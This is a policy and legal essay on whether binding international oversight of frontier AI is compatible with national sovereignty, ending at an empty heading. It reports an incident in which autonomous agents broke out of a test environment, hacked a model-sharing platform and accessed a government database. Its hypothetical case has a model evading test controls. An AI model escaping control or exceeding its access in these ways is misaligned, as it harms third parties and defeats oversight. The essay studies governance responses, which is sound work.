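# Binding International Oversight of Frontier AI and the Claim of National Sovereignty

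## What binding oversight would require and which governments reject it

Binding international oversight of frontier AI would place some decisions about the most capable AI systems with a body that no single country controls, and legally oblige states to accept its decisions. No such body exists, but diplomats now discuss the proposal. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an essay from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In the same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The meeting followed a July incident in which a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform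 where developers share AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

The United States told the Council that it would not accept global governance of AI, and that each people should make its own rules through its own representatives. Many other governments want common rules, but most ask for something much weaker than binding oversight.

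### The terms of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the systems that developers are training to surpass them. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a system. In training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Regulators like to measure compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a system will be able to do until it exists.

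Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory and its legal independence from other states. Two clauses of the UN Charter protect it. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", which makes Barbados and China legal equals. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, unless the Security Council is taking enforcement measures to protect international peace. Neither clause stops a state from using its sovereignty to accept limits by treaty, and the subject of a treaty it ratifies is then, to that extent, no longer a purely domestic matter. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in 1923 that the reach of domestic jurisdiction depends on the development of international relations. Whether training an AI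 model in Texas is a domestic matter can therefore change as those relations develop.

The right of self-determination belongs to peoples, not to the states that hold sovereignty. Article 1, which is identical in the two international human rights covenants of 1966, gives the right to "all peoples", who by virtue of it "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". Governments exercise this right on their people's behalf. A government with no mandate from its people can therefore still rely on the state's sovereignty when it invokes national independence, but it has a much weaker claim to speak for the people's choice. Both leading AI powers have accepted Article 1 by ratifying one of the covenants. The United States ratified the one on civil and political rights, China ratified the one on economic and social rights, and each has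 only signed the other.

Legitimacy has two senses that speakers often confuse. Philosophers mostly mean the right to rule. A legitimate body in this sense may make decisions for others, and they have reason to comply even when they would have decided differently. Social scientists often mean the widespread belief that a body has that right. Governments could greatly trust an agency that still lacked the right to overrule a parliament, and a long list of signatures under a declaration is evidence only about belief. Unless qualified, legitimacy here means the right to rule.

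### Six measures and what each takes from a state

"Oversight" covers measures that differ enormously in what a state gives up. Here they run from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Measure | What a state must do | What it no longer decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Report serious AI accidents and attacks to other states or a central body | Whether to keep an accident secret |
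| Shared testing standards | Make developers test their models by agreed methods | How to measure danger |
| Inspection | Admit foreign inspectors to data centres and records | Who may enter and look |
| Licensing of training runs | Forbid large runs that lack an international permit | Whether a particular run may begin |
| Compute cap | Keep every run under an agreed ceiling | How large a system its developers may train |
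| Moratorium | Halt all training above some threshold until states agree to resume | Whether to advance the technology at all |

The lightest measure, a duty to notify, has a well-known precedent. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, states adopted a convention that obliges them to notify their neighbours of nuclear accidents with effects across borders. Such a duty takes little from a government except the option of staying silent. Testing standards constrain a government somewhat more, since it might believe the agreed tests measure the wrong things, but it still judges the results itself. Inspection brings foreign officials into the country, which raises fears of espionage, but inspectors who can only look and report do not change who makes decisions about a training run. Licensing does, because it lets an outside body approve or refuse the run.

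The order of the upper half is open to argument. A compute cap is stricter than a licence in one way, because a developer cannot exceed it however well it behaves. But negotiators can write the cap into the treaty as a number that every parliament sees before ratifying, while a licensing body would keep exercising judgment in cases no parliament foresaw. A government that worries mainly about giving foreign officials open-ended discretion might reasonably prefer the cap.

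Whether a measure is binding also doesn't depend on how far-reaching it is. Companies and states can voluntarily promise any of the six, including a moratorium, and a treaty can make even the mildest compulsory.

### An example agency

Arguments about sovereignty become vague when they don't specify the institution, so this section considers a hypothetical treaty that would create an agency with power to license, inspect and suspend.

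A developer in a member state who plans a training run above 10^26 FLOP must first obtain a licence. The developer applies through its own government and describes the size and location of the run, the safety tests it will carry out and its protection against theft. The agency may grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. Its inspectors may enter any data centre in a member state that is large enough for such a run, count the chips and examine records of how they have been used. If an incident or tests during a run point to serious danger, the agency may order a suspension. The agency has no police, so the member state must carry out the order under its own law, and breaks the treaty if it does not.

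Only a small group of developers would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in large training runs, would need about 2.9 million days to reach it. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 such chips. Universities and ordinary businesses do not train on that scale. California's frontier AI statute of 2025 uses the same figure to define a frontier model, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models from a tenth of it.

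The agency has no authority over smaller models or over how a member state uses AI in its schools, courts and hospitals, and it imposes no general cap. The treaty by itself creates no duties for states that have not joined it. This description leaves open who sits on the agency's board, how votes count, whether a developer can appeal and how a member may leave. The sovereignty objection is stronger against some answers to these questions than against others.

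In a hypothetical hard case, a company begins a licensed training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and in the sixth week the half-trained model gets around the controls on one of its tests. The national regulator investigates and accepts the company's fix, but the international agency does not and orders a suspension. The legislature debates the suspension, and a clear majority, with the support of voters, wants the run to continue.

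### The law and the UN bodies that exist

Nothing in force resembles this agency. The nearest thing to a worldwide AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024 and open to countries outside Europe. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention covers the whole lifecycle of AI systems and aims to ensure respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

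The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI will bind the states that ratify it once it enters into force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By September 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis that draws on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* dates that ratification to 15 May. The Union is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed, which under the law of treaties obliges them only to refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose. Jimoh calls the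 convention in its present state "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of hard law but its institutions have yet to start work.

Entry into force would not bring the convention much closer to the example agency. It sets no duties aimed at frontier models and has no compute threshold. Its Conference of the Parties can interpret the text and follow its application, but it is not a court and, as Portfolio points out, cannot impose sanctions. The convention also largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which is mostly what a training run involves, though it does cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States may exempt activities that protect their national security. For private companies, which include nearly all frontier developers, each state can choose between applying the convention's own obligations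 and taking other suitable measures.

The UN has two newer bodies, neither of which can bind anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess evidence. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a place to discuss the evidence. When Guterres launched it in September 2025, one of the goals he named was to make different national regimes work together (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

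If the UN Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose measures that bind every UN member, including those that did not agree to them. But the United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council cannot impose oversight on either of them.

### The governments that want more

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carries the names of 22 leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports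 of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when systems cross certain capability thresholds.

*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described this as a call for binding oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the leaders' text, which promises only to explore an institution. On the scale above, the leaders ask for notification and common testing, and their request for "verification" may include inspection. Stubb himself would like a body within the UN similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, he told Politico that the options should stay open so that people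 do not reject the body merely because it is part of the UN.

The first list of signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary nevertheless told the Security Council two days later that the country was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By November the Finnish and Norwegian list had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

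Singapore came closest to asking for a treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states must explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Balakrishnan also saw a possible need for an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, the strongest option, because of the rivalry between two superpowers and the amount of money at stake.

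At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to establish, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reported. He was a little more cautious at the close of the meeting, asking states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Under his plan, independent experts would examine advanced models and states would report serious incidents across borders, but he wants compatible national approaches rather than a single global one, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Gill said the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

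Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and host of that summit, was asked whether her government should be able to cut off a foreign company's model in an emergency. She said yes, and wanted that power as a condition of purchase. She added that small states are often not heard on the rules that affect them. An emergency cutoff would constrain companies in other countries without requiring a world regulator. Her demand shows that the governments asking for control over AI are also defending their authority at home.

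Licences for training runs, compute caps and a halt appear in none of these proposals.

### China

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 15 September that China always supports the UN as the main channel of global AI governance, the state-owned Global Times reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Beijing is also promoting a body of its own design, a World AI Cooperation Organization, and briefed representatives of more than 70 states and international organisations on the plan at the end of July, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* (2026).

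Some observers conclude that China would accept oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to it within the UN framework. That is probably fair, but supporting a venue does not mean consenting to inspectors. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every state has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай призова за развитие на изкуствения интелект в полза на човечеството*. He attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly and said that technology giants should submit to regulation by law, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Sada El-Balad's *الصين* reports that in late November he warned the Council against stretching the idea of national security too far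 and against technological barriers.

These are also arguments from sovereignty, though Fu directs them at American restrictions on technology, above all the rules on chip exports, while Washington directs its own at international institutions. Because Beijing insists on each state's right to choose its technologies, it could later use the same argument against any agency that refused a licence to a Chinese laboratory. None of the statements cited here accepts or rejects an agency's power to refuse licences.

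### The United States

US officials explicitly and repeatedly rejected international oversight of AI throughout the year. In February Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an audience in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. On 23 September he told the Security Council that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. The administration now prefers the word "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the refusal is not limited to future systems. Kratsios said that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf" and told the other delegations,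 "You should do the same for your people."

In that last sentence, Kratsios turned an American refusal into a general rule under which every people, not only Americans, governs AI at home. It is the most careful official version of the objection, and it appeals more to self-determination than to state authority alone.

Other officials gave "sovereignty" a different meaning. On 25 June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented "innovation sovereignty" at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quoted him as saying that the measure of sovereignty in the AI age is "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". Kratsios had said something similar in New Delhi, where he described "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. Both definitions treat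 sovereignty as a capability, which a country could have while obeying an international regulator and which most countries with full legal independence lack. Sovereignty in this sense is therefore not a direct argument against the example agency, unless the agency's decisions would keep a country from contributing to breakthroughs.

President Trump restated the position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He conceded in the same speech that the technology had "some bad elements" that called for very careful management. The administration's approach to managing them is domestic and largely voluntary. Kratsios pointed to work with the laboratories on testing and to existing law enforcement powers, and in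 September Trump had technology executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

These governments are slightly more flexible in practice than in their speeches. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which belongs near the bottom of the scale. Kratsios told the Council that his government supports international dialogue so long as it does not drift towards governance. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him more fully, and there he rejects "a global regulator" by name. That phrase describes the example agency far better than it describes anything Finland, Singapore or Guterres has proposed.

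The American speeches also combine a claim about who has the right to decide with claims about what works. Kratsios said that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States leads China "by a lot". These practical claims would be much weaker if an international agency turned out to slow growth only slightly and to restrain both rivals equally. Such evidence would not undermine the claim that Americans should regulate through their own representatives, because that claim is about who has the right to decide, even if an outside body would decide well.

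## The sovereignty objection, premise by premise

Kratsios told the other governments on the Security Council to legislate for their own peoples, as Americans would for theirs. The argument behind that advice has four steps.

1. A people has a right to decide its own affairs.
2. The rules for developing AI in its country are among those affairs.
3. Binding oversight moves decisions about those rules to a body that the people does not control.
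4. Therefore a people may refuse binding oversight.

The last line is vague, because a state can refuse by staying out of a treaty, by leaving it, by breaking it or by resisting pressure to join. The premises support some of these much better than others.

### Why a people should decide

Few people reject the first premise outright. As the political philosopher Anna Stilz points out in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), most agree that the liberation of colonial peoples was a moral triumph. Few would change their minds on learning that some colony had competent administrators. It is harder to say exactly what colonial subjects lacked.

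One argument for sovereignty is that people who make their own laws have a kind of freedom they would lack under laws made by someone else, even good ones. Sceptics object that a citizen with one vote among a hundred million has a say but no control. *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* responds with the idea of joint authorship. A law can express intentions that citizens hold jointly, which makes them its authors as a group even though none of them is its sole author.

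On this account, the example agency's suspension looks hard to justify in the hard case, because the legislature and the voters want the training run to continue and the suspension expresses somebody else's intention. But citizens don't jointly author every ruling of their own regulators and judges either, only the statutes under which those officials act. If their legislature ratified the treaty, they authored the licensing scheme in much the same way, except that a legislature can amend its own statute alone but needs the other members to amend a treaty.

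In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) defends the first premise without relying on democracy. He was answering four critics of his book on just war, who complained that his ban on military intervention shielded tyrants. He replied that the ban protects the political community that usually underlies a state, and that a government is only the community's instrument. Its members have a right to live in a historic community and to express their inherited culture through political forms that they work out among themselves. Foreigners know too little of that history to judge whether a government suits its people, so they must presume a "fit" between the two unless its absence is radically apparent, as when a government massacres or enslaves its own subjects. Charles Beitz, one of the four critics, later identified collective self-determination as the central value in this view and stressed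 how much the view differs from the traditional picture of a society of states (*The Moral Standing of States Revisited*).

Walzer tests his position on an invented case in which Algerian revolutionaries promise a secular democracy but produce a repressive religious dictatorship, though one with deep roots in Algerian history. The Swedish government has a chemical that it could add to the water supply to turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats, who would not feel they had lost anything. Walzer assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better, but he is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. Nobody would fight or die, and women would gain equal rights, so the only remaining objection is that outsiders made the change. By the same reasoning, an outside body that gave a country wiser AI rules than it would have made for itself would still take something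 from it.

The comparison is limited because the Algerians never agreed to the chemical, while a member state did agree to the treaty. Walzer's doubts about global politics also apply only in part. He fears that a brutal outcome in a worldwide political arena would leave people no refuge and no examples of political alternatives. An agency that licenses a few very large training runs would have far less power than a world government. But if it set the safety practice of every frontier developer, there would be a real drawback, because no country could show that a different practice works better.

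Stilz asks more of a state than Walzer does. In *Territorial Sovereignty*, Stilz (2019) argues that a state has the right to rule only if it protects certain essential rights of its subjects, respects those rights in outsiders, and reflects its population's shared will about who should rule them and how. She explained in an interview, *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession* (Morales-Gálvez, 2021), that a shared will is a widely held intention to associate politically and support common institutions, which is compatible with ordinary political disagreement. People governed this way can regard the state as their own institution instead of a hostile or alien power.

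An example from university life in Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* closely fits the hard case. Stilz says that she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire but wants the department to decide by its own procedures. If the dean overruled the department, she would consider herself disrespected, even if the dean imposed the candidate she had preferred. Similarly, a voter who thinks the half-trained model is dangerous and is glad the run has stopped could still complain that the decision belonged to the legislature.

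A review of Stilz's *Territorial Sovereignty* in *Ethics & International Affairs* observes that a single world state could also protect basic justice, so her case for separate states depends on self-determination. But her book, as quoted in Jurkevics's *Book Review*, "does not justify the full set of sovereign rights that states claim".

### Whether rules for AI are a people's own affair

The best defence of the second premise starts from moral disagreement. Suppose one country would accept a somewhat higher risk of accidents in exchange for faster medical research and another would not. Better measurement would show both countries how large the risk is, but not how much of it to accept. Van der Vossen's *Self-Determination and Moral Variation* describes a common argument of this type: international rules should be modest in content because self-determination seems to involve a social process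 by which groups develop their own shared moral codes.

The fact that a country's decisions affect foreigners, as American decisions about AI affect Kenyans, is not enough to defeat the premise. Stilz borrows Robert Nozick's example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer changes all their lives, but none of them gets a vote. Harvard did not owe the 35,315 applicants it rejected in 2016 a say in its admissions policy, and the Navajo Nation may choose the language of instruction in its schools regardless of the effect on sellers of English textbooks.

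In each of these examples, though, justice limits what the decision-maker may do. Harvard may not turn applicants away because of their race. Stilz applies the same limits of justice to states and accepts that international courts or regulatory bodies may hold them to those limits. The second premise therefore depends on whether a training run that endangers people abroad falls within them.

The phrase "AI sovereignty" makes the premise seem broader than it needs to be. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) defines it as a state's capacity to develop, deploy and control AI systems free from foreign dependence or manipulation. It cites an index from the think tank CNAS that counted nearly 130 such national initiatives in more than 50 countries by January 2026. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) finds that the phrase combines separate claims about infrastructure,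 capability and regulation, which the example agency affects very differently.

Infrastructure sovereignty means national or regional control over data centres, computing power and cloud services. Its main purpose is resilience. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A government that builds its own cloud to avoid such disruption would deal with the agency only if a data centre were large enough for a run above 10^26 FLOP. Even then, the country would admit inspectors but keep the building and everything in it.

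Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train frontier-class models at home. The agency could block such training by refusing a licence. The American officials who define sovereignty as contributing to breakthroughs mean something close to this ambition. Stauffacher thinks the competition it creates can erode a country's incentive to accept outside safety constraints. Most governments cannot yet afford to train such models, but they may still care about the restriction because they hope to afford the training later.

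Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on matters such as deployment, data and content. The agency would leave nearly all of this to national governments and take over only the safety of the largest training runs. Stauffacher proposes a similar division, with binding rules only for extreme risks, and argues that agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development does not meaningfully constrain any country's. But although every country can agree to avoid a catastrophe, a national regulator may disagree with the agency about whether a particular training run risks one. In that case, the agency's judgment would constrain the country considerably.

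Dividing up the phrase narrows what defenders of the objection have to prove. They must show that the rules for a handful of enormous training runs are a people's own affair, and they cannot do so by pointing to AI in schools or courts.

### What moves, and what sort of body receives it

The third premise is true of licensing but not of notification, testing standards or inspection, and it is strongest where the agency uses discretion. Governments also have two complaints about the agency that would take over the decision. These complaints depend on how the agency works, unlike the values behind the first premise.

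The first premise concerns secrecy. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and a thief can remove the model's safeguards. Kurosaki compares such a theft with the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, made public in 2015, in which intruders took the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people. He argues that those records contained information about American capability, whereas model weights are the capability itself. Democracies and dictatorships therefore have equally good reason to worry about foreign inspectors near the weights.

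But this worry is mostly about how inspection works. Inspectors can count chips and check how long they ran without seeing the weights, although usage records might still reveal training methods or military work in the same building. According to Kurosaki, the United States has carefully avoided a clear position on whether sovereignty is an independent legal rule in cyberspace. Such a rule would constrain its own intelligence agencies. It would therefore be awkward for the United States to claim that inspection itself violates sovereignty, since inspectors would be admitted under a treaty and it will not say whether even a foreign spy in its networks violates its sovereignty.

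The second complaint is that international bodies are slow and unaccountable. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told a conference in Singapore in October 2026 that the world could not hand cybersecurity to global institutions with "slow-moving, bureaucratized deliberation", according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

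Delay by the agency would be expensive. A developer would need about 87,000 of the chips described earlier to finish the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If each chip costs, say, two dollars an hour, a suspension wastes about four million dollars a day. A slow agency might also fail to stop a dangerous run before it finished. Deadlines, and a rule that a suspension lapses unless the board confirms it, would address much of this complaint. They would not address the objection that citizens should make their own laws, because even a fast and competent agency would be overruling the legislature.

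### Four things a state might mean by refusing

Declining to join is the easiest refusal to defend. If a people could only say yes to a treaty, ratification would not be a decision. Joint authorship, Walzer's respect for communities and Stilz's shared will all support the right to say no, as does the ordinary law of treaties. But a state that stays out keeps the duties it already had, including any duty to protect foreigners from danger.

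Leaving is harder to justify, though the argument does support it. The voters who live under the treaty in twenty years will not be the ones whose representatives ratified it. Stilz holds that a people must have some way to revoke its authorisation of the regime that rules it, and a treaty with no exit would deny it a similar power. But the other members have restrained their own developers on the understanding that this state would too. They can fairly ask for notice, particularly when the ratifying legislature accepted a notice period. The argument therefore gives a people good grounds to insist on an exit clause, but weaker grounds to leave overnight to escape one suspension.

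Defying the agency while remaining a member is a different matter. The Permanent Court of International Justice dealt with a claim of this kind in its first contentious judgment, the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the Kiel Canal open to the vessels of all nations at peace with it. In March 1921, Germany turned away an English steamship, chartered by a French company, that was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany cited the neutrality orders it had issued for the war between Poland and Russia. The ship waited eleven days, then lost two more going round by the Danish straits. Britain, France, Italy and Japan brought the case against Germany.

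Germany argued that such a broad right of passage would deprive it of its rights as a neutral power, which were an essential part of its sovereignty and which it could not have renounced in advance. The court ruled against Germany, saying that a treaty that obliges a state to do something restricts how the state exercises its sovereign rights but does not abandon sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". A survey of treaty law for the International Law Commission repeated the point (United Nations, *Law of Treaties*, 1952) and added that protected states, which had another state conduct their foreign relations, usually had no power to make treaties. In that respect, the power to bind itself by treaty makes a state more sovereign.

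The judgment also gives a reluctant member some protection. Because Article 380 limited Germany's sovereign rights, the court accepted that it should read the clause narrowly in case of doubt, though not so narrowly as to contradict its plain terms. Under the example treaty, a power to suspend a run when tests point to serious danger plainly covers the hard case. But if the agency ordered the company to delete the model, or claimed authority over runs below 10^26 FLOP, the state could rely on the treaty itself and reasonably answer that it never agreed to that.

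Versailles is an uncomfortable precedent, since the victors imposed it on a defeated Germany. The judgment settles the legal effect of a treaty commitment, but not how free consent must be to bind morally. The reasoning is much stronger for a treaty that a parliament debated and ratified in peacetime. Stilz reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds. She favours "self-binding" arrangements among states over a world government with executive powers, and thinks they reflect collective self-determination rather than violate it. In the hard case, then, the majority that wants the run to continue conflicts with an earlier decision of the same people. It may try to change that decision or withdraw from the treaty, but the four-line argument does not entitle it to keep the treaty's benefits while ignoring the order.

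The remaining claim is that a non-party should be free from coercion. This argument is very strong against military force, which is the case Walzer wrote about, but much weaker against milder pressure. Walzer rules out outsiders determining a country's constitutional arrangements, but he says in a footnote that he does not mean to exclude every use of diplomatic and economic pressure, and he admits that the line will be hard to draw.

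If Americans may decide their own affairs, as the first premise holds, then so may the Dutch and the Japanese, and those affairs include whom they sell chip-making equipment to. When several countries refuse to trade with an unlicensed developer, they exercise the same right that the non-party invokes. The non-party has a better complaint if the pressure is so severe that staying out of the agreement is no longer a real option.

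### Who is entitled to object

Whether a government without an electoral mandate is entitled to make the four-line argument depends on how it defends the first premise. It cannot appeal to joint authorship, because its subjects did not write its AI policy together. Walzer's defence helps it most. He holds that foreigners must presume that even an undemocratic state fits its people in some way, and must treat it as legitimate when they consider intervening. However, he explicitly allows anyone to argue that such a state is illegitimate, so his presumption protects the government from invasion but not from criticism during negotiations.

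Stilz's test falls between these. She thinks a people can govern itself without elections. A constitutional monarchy would qualify if its subjects accepted it after free deliberation, if it protected their basic rights, and if they had some way to start constitutional reform. A government that censors debate about AI and jails its critics fails the test, even if most of its subjects agree with it, because they didn't form that agreement freely. But if a dictator has no right to decide for a people, that right still belongs to the people and doesn't pass to foreign diplomats or an international agency.

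The sovereignty objection also runs into difficulty in democracies. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments sometimes write as if they accept this. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to keeping their laws on digital technology in line with international human rights obligations, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. If a company's board decides whether to train a model, an agency that refuses a licence takes that decision from the board, and it is not obvious that the people have lost anything.

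A good reply is that a people may choose to leave a decision to private firms. Democracies deliberately leave newspapers to editors and most investment to investors. Deregulation is a policy, and voters can elect a party that promises it. Chesterman's own evidence shows that states retain formidable powers over markets, chips and the firms themselves. The Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Whether or not either decision was wise, the electorate's choice of government changed the rules.

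The reply works only where legislators have actually chosen to leave the matter to firms. They have not made that choice if they do not know that a training run is under way or cannot find out what its tests showed. The objection is strongest in the hard case, because there the national regulator investigates and the legislature debates. It would be much weaker in a country where the company answered to no regulator and the public learned of the failed test from a newspaper a year later.

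The reply also applies to treaty agencies, which its users may not want. If a people can hand decisions about frontier AI to a company's directors and remain self-governing, it can also do so when it hands some of them to a treaty agency. Someone who defends the first arrangement cannot call the second a surrender of self-government merely because other people make the decisions. The remaining difference is how the people would get the power back. A legislature can reclaim it from a company by passing a law, but to reclaim it from the agency, it must either persuade the other members to change the treaty or leave it.

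## Risks that cross borders as a limit on self-determination

The sovereignty objection assumes that the rules for developing AI in a country are its people's own affair. Stilz accepts that justice limits what a state may do to outsiders, and a training run that endangers people abroad could exceed those limits. International law has had a rule about such dangers since the mid-twentieth century, when a dispute over smoke led to it.

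### The no-harm rule

A lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In the Ottawa Convention of 1935, Canada and the United States agreed to leave the matter to an American, a Canadian and a Belgian arbitrator. Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case* summarises their awards. In 1938 the arbitrators ordered Canada to pay $78,000 for damage since 1932, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. They also put the smelter under a temporary regime while two scientists, one named by each state, supervised a study of the fumes, according to *Direito Internacional do Ambiente*. In their final decision, in 1941, they held that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence is clear and convincing.

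The arbitrators held Canada responsible for the damage even though a private company ran the smelter. A government therefore can't escape the rule by arguing that a company trains the model. The standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, is less helpful for AI because it suits damage that has already happened. Farmers could show the arbitrators scorched crops, but nobody can produce such evidence of a disaster that a model still in training might cause next year.

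The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in other states. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts who draft rules for states to adopt. The articles define risk by the combined effect of probability and magnitude, and include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A very low probability of harm that is merely significant falls outside the definition, but a government cannot dismiss a dangerous activity just because disaster is unlikely.

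The Commission's test of risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer would have seen, even if the people in charge saw nothing. An activity can also become risky after it has begun, as when an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous. In the hard case, the model gets around the controls on a test in the sixth week. That discovery might bring the run within the articles, even though nobody had reason to worry when the run began.

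These articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. The principle behind them has more authority, because the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that states' duty to prevent environmental damage beyond their borders is part of international law.

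It is uncertain whether the articles cover AI, because the Commission limited them to harm through "physical consequences" to exclude the effects of monetary and similar policies. In the Commission's own example, the articles cover the danger that stockpiled weapons will explode in storage, but not the danger that somebody will fire them in a war. By analogy, they would cover an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, but not a criminal's use of a released model to design a pathogen. But an escaped agent travels as data, and a government could plausibly argue that the Commission did not have data in mind. That government would still have to deal with the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, which forbids a state to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, whether or not the harm is physical. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup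 Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI, and such efforts could settle the question.

### What a careful state owes its neighbours

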